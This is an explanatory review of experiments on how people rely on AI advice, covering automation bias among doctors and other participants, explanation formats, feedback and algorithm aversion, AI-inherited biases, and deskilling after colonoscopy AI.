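An explanation can help people catch an error only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), who also ran the Eurovision experiment, asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would complete their studies or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students before and after seeing the advice of an AI that was right about 11 of them. The analysis covered 283 people. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw the same kind of information about important factors, presented as highlights, a bar chart or text.

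The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer for one student in that student's explanation, for participants who saw text or a bar chart. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Participants were still about as accurate as those in an earlier laboratory test, which weakens the researchers' initial interpretation that people missed it because they were not trying.

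People had little reason to read that explanation closely, because it came with the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, which was correct. Across the experiment, people spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Skipping the explanation saves effort when the person and the AI are both right, but when they make the same mistake, a person who skips it may miss the only warning.

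When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right from wrong advice to some extent, but the explanations did not clearly improve this ability. Text was the most persuasive explanation format for people with no previous experience of AI. They switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. People with AI experience who read text switched to right advice 51.1% of the time and to wrong advice 36.9% of the time, close to the average for all participants.

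The comparison between formats is less reliable than these figures suggest. Spillner and colleagues collected the data for text and bar charts in a later round, after replacing a simulated AI with a trained model. The two AIs were equally accurate but may have made different mistakes. They also analysed this question only after finding that people had not read the explanations as expected, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

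### Screening ideas for a health challenge

An experiment with MIT Solve, which runs social innovation competitions, tested AI explanations on real submissions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons.

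Successive versions of the resulting paper emphasise different findings. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) presents explanations fairly favourably. People who engaged more closely with the AI's advice on objective criteria overruled it more often, especially if they saw its reasons. But the researchers did not assign how closely people engaged, so those who engaged more may have been more sceptical to begin with.

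The newest version compares decisions with the judgment of a panel of four experts. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Black-box recommendations are those given without reasons. The two versions' findings are compatible, because a few attentive people could have used the reasons to overrule the AI while most found them persuasive.

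Seeing reasons mainly affected which recommendations people followed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% for people who had not seen its recommendations. People who saw reasons were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject an entry. They passed fewer entries that the panel would have rejected, but turned down more that it would have advanced. Both articles repeat the paper's claim that wrong rejections increased substantially, but neither gives a figure.

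The researchers suggest that people give more weight to negative information and find it easier to justify rejecting an uncertain idea than supporting it. GPT-4 gave screeners reasons to reject an entry, and they could accept those reasons without examining the proposal themselves. This fits both accounts of why explanations fail, because checking the reasons would have taken effort, and even thorough checking could not have shown whether an early idea would succeed.

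The same uncertainty applies to the experts' judgment. A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is one that four experts disagreed with, and some of the ideas they favoured may fail. The harm of a wrong rejection also depends on what an organisation wants to avoid. Rejecting a good idea early may end its chances, but the researchers suggest that making people more cautious may be useful in fraud detection or quality control.

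## Are experts protected from wrong AI advice?

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, who had little knowledge to check an AI's answer against. Professionals should notice more of its mistakes. The best trials with professionals come from medicine. They show that experienced doctors usually resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but that it still often makes them less accurate.

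"Expertise" can mean knowing the domain, such as what a tumour looks like on a scan, or knowing the system's weak points, such as a tendency to misread scans of older patients. It can also mean being confident. A senior radiologist may not know how a new AI fails, and a confident radiologist may be wrong.

### Experience in reading scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group did so 19.8% of the time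 and the most experienced 45.5%.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. The drop therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans of brain arteries both with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. In a third experiment, from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 residents, doctors still training as radiologists, chose the next step for 15 fictional breast patients described in text by GPT-4 Turbo.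 Each case came in two versions, both with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in one of them.

| Outcome | Change in advice | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammogram in the right category** | Right suggestion → wrong suggestion | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| **Brain scan rated clear** | No AI → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
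| **Right next step for a breast patient** | Right estimate → wrong estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | No such group | 90.7% → 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but only the mammogram study found a large drop in accuracy among the most experienced readers. The other two studies were small. Each figure in the brain-scan study was based on 30 readings, and the study of residents had ten in each group. Their tasks may also have been easier to judge without relying on the AI. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so they did not have to spot anything on an image, and the wrong risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones. A mammogram category that is slightly too high or too low is probably harder to dismiss.

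The residents' ratings of the AI are the best evidence that domain knowledge protected the advanced residents. On a five-point scale, they gave correct estimates a median confidence of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. The advanced residents were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more suspicious of AI. They had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, but they were also further into their training, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

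An expert's knowledge helps less if the AI changes where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly suggested that mammograms showing cancer were clear. Readers made more errors of omission, with the median share of cancers they detected falling from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers on these scans less often and for less time.

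### Adapting bad advice

In these experiments, an answer was either right or wrong, but doctors choosing a treatment can also adopt part of a recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers' AI model found the 100 most similar cases in hospital records and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. When they tested it on the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' treatments. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, where doctors most want help.

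The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five sepsis experts had already rated. Without AI, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though always following it would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The improvement over unaided decisions could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but the physicians clearly did much better than they would have by always following the AI.

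Physicians chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and this increase was not measurably smaller when the advice was poor. But they seemed to adapt some of the poor advice, for example by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, treatments one step away from the recommendation were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. An experiment that recorded only whether physicians followed or rejected the advice could not have detected this.

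The reason the physicians adapted the advice is less certain. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation made them reconsider the patient. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said something like this, though five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

Lists of options worked less well. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9% of the time. Wrong warnings also discouraged them from choosing good treatments. When the list was poor, they chose the treatments on it in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

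A ranked list of diagnoses also seemed to mislead radiologists in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The experiment gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, and 77 of them also saw advice from GPT-4. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about 25% to 31% of the time when GPT-4 gave it alone, without step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came first in a list of five. The researchers suggest that a list of five feels complete, so people stop looking for other possibilities. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and on only four to seven of the 20 cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

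Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But they repeated 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, about as many as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without the reasoning, so the gain may not contradict the evidence that explanations rarely help people catch errors. GPT-4 was itself right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness, but not when they compared only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

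### Knowing where a system goes wrong

A doctor who knows medicine well may still not know how a particular AI fails. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used case notes and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

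Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added or removed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations revealed the biased model's fault. A member of the research team told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and that the explanation highlighted their body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that other explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that neither is a sound basis for the diagnosis. But the explanations reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from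 a 7.2-point improvement to a slight worsening. Fok and Weld's point about lung cancer may apply here too, because knowing that one diagnosis is unsound doesn't tell a clinician which one is right.

General training in AI may not give doctors this kind of knowledge either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

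Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average difference. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't establish whether the training helped, only that it did not prevent the harm. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good recommendations.

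A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave doctors more specific information about the AI. It used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians trained in AI, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. These physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. It also doesn't show that doctors can learn a system's weak points for themselves, because the traffic light marked the doubtful cases for them.

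### Experts who reject good advice

Experts also reject advice that would have corrected them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, with cited passages from textbooks and guidelines. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

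In 171 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The physician switched to the AI's answer in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. In another 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. Although the two rates are almost the same, the physicians failed to correct 61 wrong answers and gave up only 17 right ones. Underreliance led to more errors than overreliance because the AI was usually right when they disagreed.

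The physicians used their own judgement of the evidence, which sometimes misled them. When they thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer, they accepted 93 of 121 right corrections but kept only 8 of their own 23 right answers when the AI was wrong. When they thought no passage supported it, they accepted 17 of 50 right corrections and kept 23 of 25 right answers. These figures don't prove that the citations caused the difference. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already doubted it may have been less inclined to see support for it.

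A well-known 2024 trial may also show underreliance, though it did not measure this directly. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those who had the model scored 76%, and those who had only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected good answers, but they may also have asked it poor questions or not used it much.

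### Confidence without better judgement

A study of tutors suggests that some resistance to AI that looks like expertise is just reluctance to change one's mind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether examples of praise for a student were effective. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for instance, instead of just saying "good job". After a short lesson on this, everyone judged some examples alone and others with advice from GPT-4, which was correct on 80% of them.

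Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others (69.6% against 71.4%). But the two groups responded differently when they were shown the AI's answers without explanations.

| | Tutors, alone → with AI | Others, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes where the AI was wrong** | 51.6% → 66.0% | 53.6% → 75.5% |
| **Mistakes where the AI was right** | 25.1% → 20.6% | 22.3% → 13.4% |

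Wrong advice harmed the tutors less than the other participants, but right advice also helped them less. Chen and colleagues report the tutors' 66.0% and the others' 75.5% as overreliance, but people were wrong on more than half of these examples even without advice. Wrong advice raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the others.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. This explanation is uncertain because the study did not measure confidence and the tutors were also much younger (average age 22, against 39 for the others). The results do show that people can resist wrong advice without being better at the task. This resistance lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. Averaged over all conditions, the tutors were 71.2% accurate and the others 74.7%.

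Unlike the tutors, the advanced radiology residents rejected wrong estimates but trusted right ones. Of the three kinds of expertise, domain knowledge therefore has the best evidence that it protects people from wrong advice, though the mammogram study shows how limited that protection can be. The bird experts also gave up most of their right answers when three pictures matched the AI's wrong label.

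### Thinking style, trust and experience with AI

Traits unrelated to people's profession may also matter. In Shaw and Nave's experiments with reasoning problems, wrong chatbot answers influenced people less if they enjoyed effortful thinking (a high need for cognition) or had high fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), and more if they had greater trust in AI.

These traits may not protect people in other tasks. People who reason well could often solve the problems themselves, so fluid intelligence in this kind of task is close to domain knowledge. Reasoning ability helps less with questions of fact, which may be why it did not protect people in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment.

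Evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI protects people from wrong advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, written explanations misled people without AI experience more often than people with it, though this comparison was unplanned. Among the US radiologists, explanation formats had broadly similar effects whether people rated their IT skills as very good or lower, and whether they had more or less than 12 years' experience in radiology.

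## Do people learn that an AI is unreliable, and what stays with them when it is gone?

People who use an AI system regularly could, in principle, learn how far to rely on it. Most experiments so far gave people little chance to do this, because the experiments were short and did not reveal the right answers. When people do see a system make mistakes, they sometimes abandon it even though it performs better than they do. An AI can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it, if they have picked up its errors or let their own skills lapse.

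### Five conversations with one assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is by talking to it repeatedly. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

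The table gives the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Person's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2** | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
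| **3** | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| **3** | Sure, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| **4** | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

People relied more on an assistant with a good record when they received feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no measurable difference to how much they relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that bad assistants become more persuasive.

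Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because the researchers decided at random who would receive it. It also shows a danger in well-founded trust, because feedback taught people about the assistant's past answers but did not help them spot its first mistake. The fifth question was the one each person had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among people whose assistant had been right in all four earlier rounds, 67% gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of. That group's relative self-reliance (RSR) was 33%, compared with 79% for people whose assistant had always been wrong.

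Trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell when feedback exposed errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build up as the assistant proved itself. In Experiment 1, when participants disagreed with the assistant that was right half the time, they sided with it in 77% of cases in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, these rates did not change systematically.

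In Experiment 1, 61% of people took the always-wrong assistant's advice on the fifth question, which they were unsure about, even after four exposed errors in a row. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. They may already have suspected that the assistant was poor, but thought their own guess was no better.

Even without feedback, people resisted the assistant more often when it was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people whose assistant had always been wrong were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

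### When the outcome comes late or never

In these experiments, feedback was immediate and clear. In ordinary life it often comes late, as with financial or dietary advice. It can also be hard to interpret, because the success of a job application or a business decision depends on much more than the AI's advice. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

Feedback can also be one-sided. A lender finds out whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected ones would have, so the lender may never discover that an AI is wrongly rejecting people. Similarly, the screeners who turned down health projects on GPT-4's advice didn't find out whether those projects would have succeeded.

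Rare errors are hard to learn from even when feedback is prompt. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who checks five answers has a 59% chance of finding no mistakes. An assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest to detect, yet people who got no feedback kept following it.

They might do better in a field they know well. Earlier research on human advisers found that people could sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, at least when the advice was a number. Someone who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know the subject, but a wrong choice between two options reveals much less.

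Experts can also judge an adviser by whether it agrees with what they are sure of. Jones and colleagues removed this clue. They opened with four questions that each participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, and had the assistant agree with two of the four answers. The results therefore apply best to people asking about subjects they don't know well, which is a common reason to ask a chatbot. The participants in the no-feedback groups were also undergraduates who earned nothing extra for being right.

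### Abandoning a better forecaster

Feedback can also make people rely on a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people react to a statistical model. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business-school students had done, based on data from their applications. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

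The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw their own forecasts beside the model's saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In one task, human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested it, while seeing a human's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one of them.

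People may have expected too much of the model. When the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only six. High expectations can't be the whole reason people chose the model less often after seeing its results, though. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

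### Why people stay with one system and leave another

In both sets of experiments, people started out trusting the system and relied on it less once they saw its errors. Whether people keep using a system therefore depends largely on whether they can see its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every forecast, and they expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors go unseen. In the chatbot experiments, the groups that got no feedback behaved in line with this expectation.

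Whether people are right to stop using an AI depends on the alternative. It was sensible to abandon the assistant that was always wrong, but people lost money by abandoning the admissions model. They needed to know whether the system made smaller or fewer errors than they did, but they seem to have reacted mainly to its making errors at all.

People also rely less on an AI when they are confident in their own answer. After four exposed errors, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 61% of people on questions they were unsure about, but only 21% on questions they were sure of. In one of the forecasting studies, participants given an easier target for earning a bonus were more confident in their own forecasts than the other participants and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

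Unlike a list of forecasts, a chatbot can also argue for its answers after making a mistake. In Experiment 3, some people had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. After four wrong answers with feedback, 21% of the conversation group followed the fifth answer, compared with 6% of the hint group.

The forecasting studies may also have encouraged people to abandon the model by making them rely on either the model or themselves for all remaining forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Most AI advisers leave the final answer to the user, so people may be less likely to reject them outright.

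An adviser's record may matter more to people when the adviser is a machine than when it is a person. In Experiment 4, some participants had a human adviser, who argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The human advisers persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model persuaded 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. This fits the finding that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. But the human advisers often argued badly even when they were right, which could also explain why a good record helped them so little.

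### Errors that outlast the AI

Even people who notice an AI's errors may later repeat them. In the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people's own first answers shifted towards the disease that the AI diagnosed too often. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is switched off.

Participants sorted tissue images by whether the patient had a fictitious disease. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant disease, and for the rest, mostly light cells did. The AI labelled almost every kind of image correctly, but it was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. The table shows how often participants misclassified those images.

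| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| **2** | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| **3** | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| **3** | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its particular mistake without it. They made very few errors on other clear-cut images, so general carelessness does not explain this. Practising alone first did not protect people when the AI's labels appeared. Noticing errors in the AI's advice was not enough either, since 58% of the people who had the AI in Experiment 2 and 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected some.

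The AI's bias also affected how people classified new images that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no correct answer. In Experiment 3, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.72 out of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used it.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels, or they may have learned a different rule from the AI. The spread to new images favours the second explanation. For participants who had learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, the AI's labels fitted a rule that 40% was enough. Someone who trusted the AI over the instructions might well adopt that rule, which they could not have learned from random errors.

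The paper describes the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so the experiments can't show how long the bias lasts. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the evidence from doctors is thinner. In a case study by Kwong and colleagues, clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, and the researchers believed that the clinicians had guessed the criteria it used.

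Warnings reduce the influence of an AI's errors but do not remove it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. People who read about the errors followed fewer wrong labels and carried less of the bias into their unaided work. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. In the last experiment, however, people with an AI still made more errors than people who had worked without one.

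An AI may have learned its bias from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants, in which people who interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves. The increase was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate biases and partly to how people see AI. If the AI then learns from those people's judgments, the bias could grow again.

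### Colonoscopies without the AI

In the tissue experiments, people learned something wrong from the AI. People might also lose a skill they already had because the AI makes it less necessary, as Bainbridge warned about the operators of automated plants. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence for it in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

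*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of about 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

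The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. But they did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI, and they had no comparison group that never used it. Once AI was in routine use, the patients doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Detection may also have varied with the season or already been falling. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may just have searched less carefully when they expected the software to do it. A loss of skill would probably take longer to reverse.

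Later papers disagree about how much weight to give the result. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) advises interpreting it cautiously, but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) treats it as a sign that skills may decline. The same review notes that randomized trials have consistently found higher detection rates while doctors are using the AI. A clinic that always runs the software might therefore still benefit overall, and the harm would fall on patients whose doctor has to work without it.

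Doctors who are still learning may be affected differently, because they have less skill to lose and more to gain from seeing growths pointed out. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial, examines whether experience makes the difference.

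### Learning architecture from wrong explanations

A learner may also receive the right answer with a wrong explanation. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn from this combination. In the study, 160 people identified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six photographs alone, then 12 more with one of four kinds of support, and finally another six alone. The AI's label was always right. One group also received GPT-4o explanations that fitted the label, while another received GPT-4o explanations that mentioned features visible in the photograph but described the style falsely. Participants could open a correct description of each style while they had AI support.

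At the end, everyone described the three styles in their own words. A language model graded these descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human markers.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first test | Score for written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| **Label only** | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
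| **Label, right explanation** | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| **Label, wrong explanation** | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The architecture experiment does not establish that wrong explanations leave people worse at a task, although Spitzer and colleagues report such a "misinformation effect" and Baer and colleagues, in the paper on heat maps and curves, cite the experiment as evidence for it. Spitzer and colleagues' main hypothesis about later performance was not supported. After the AI was gone, people who had read wrong explanations scored 2.1 points lower than people who had seen labels alone, or an eighth of a photograph per person, and 9.2 points lower than people who had read right explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.085 for the larger one). The people who had read wrong explanations also did better than people who had never had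 the AI.

Even the 9.2-point gap probably overstates the difference. The people who read correct explanations happened to start with a higher score, and they improved by almost exactly as much as people who saw only labels, so most of the learning seems to have come from the labels. The labels were always correct, so they worked much like the feedback in the chatbot experiments.

The paper also points out that accuracy fell most sharply among people with wrong explanations when the AI's support ended. Their accuracy dropped 13.1 points more than that of the group without AI. But the figure was 12.9 points for people who had seen only labels, so the wrong explanations added almost nothing. Anyone who copies correct labels will score well with the AI and worse without it, even if they are learning the whole time, so the drop doesn't show that people forgot anything.

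The clearer effect was on people's written reasoning. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They did not score reliably lower than people who had read right explanations or had no AI. This modest evidence suggests that wrong explanations can leave people less able to say what distinguishes one style from another, even when they can still classify buildings about as well.

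One possible reason is that people learned to recognise the styles from the labelled photographs but took the words they used to describe them from the explanations. A test that counts only right answers would miss this kind of harm, which matters most in jobs where people have to justify a decision or teach someone else. The experiment took about 15 minutes, and every explanation in the affected group was wrong. In ordinary use, people would see both right and wrong explanations over a much longer period, and this experiment can't show whether the errors would then fade or build up.

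## How do groups, second opinions and accountability change reliance?

Juries, hiring committees and medical teams decide together, but most experiments on AI advice study people deciding alone. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju point out in *When in Doubt!* that researchers still know little about how people work with AI in pairs and groups. A colleague or second adviser may catch an error or just make everyone more confident in it. Having to answer for a decision could make people check more carefully or choose whatever is easiest to defend.

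### Do groups catch more errors?

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three. Participants judged whether real defendants would reoffend within two years, and they saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. After practising with feedback, each group discussed six cases in a chatroom, where the first message gave COMPAS's prediction, and had to agree on an answer.

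| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed right predictions** | 63% | 76% |
| **Followed wrong predictions** | 53% | 68% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their small lead in accuracy could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases, so the benefit of following it when it was right and the harm of following it when it was wrong nearly cancelled out. If people followed an AI that was right 80% of the time at the same rates, groups would be about 67% accurate and individuals about 60%.

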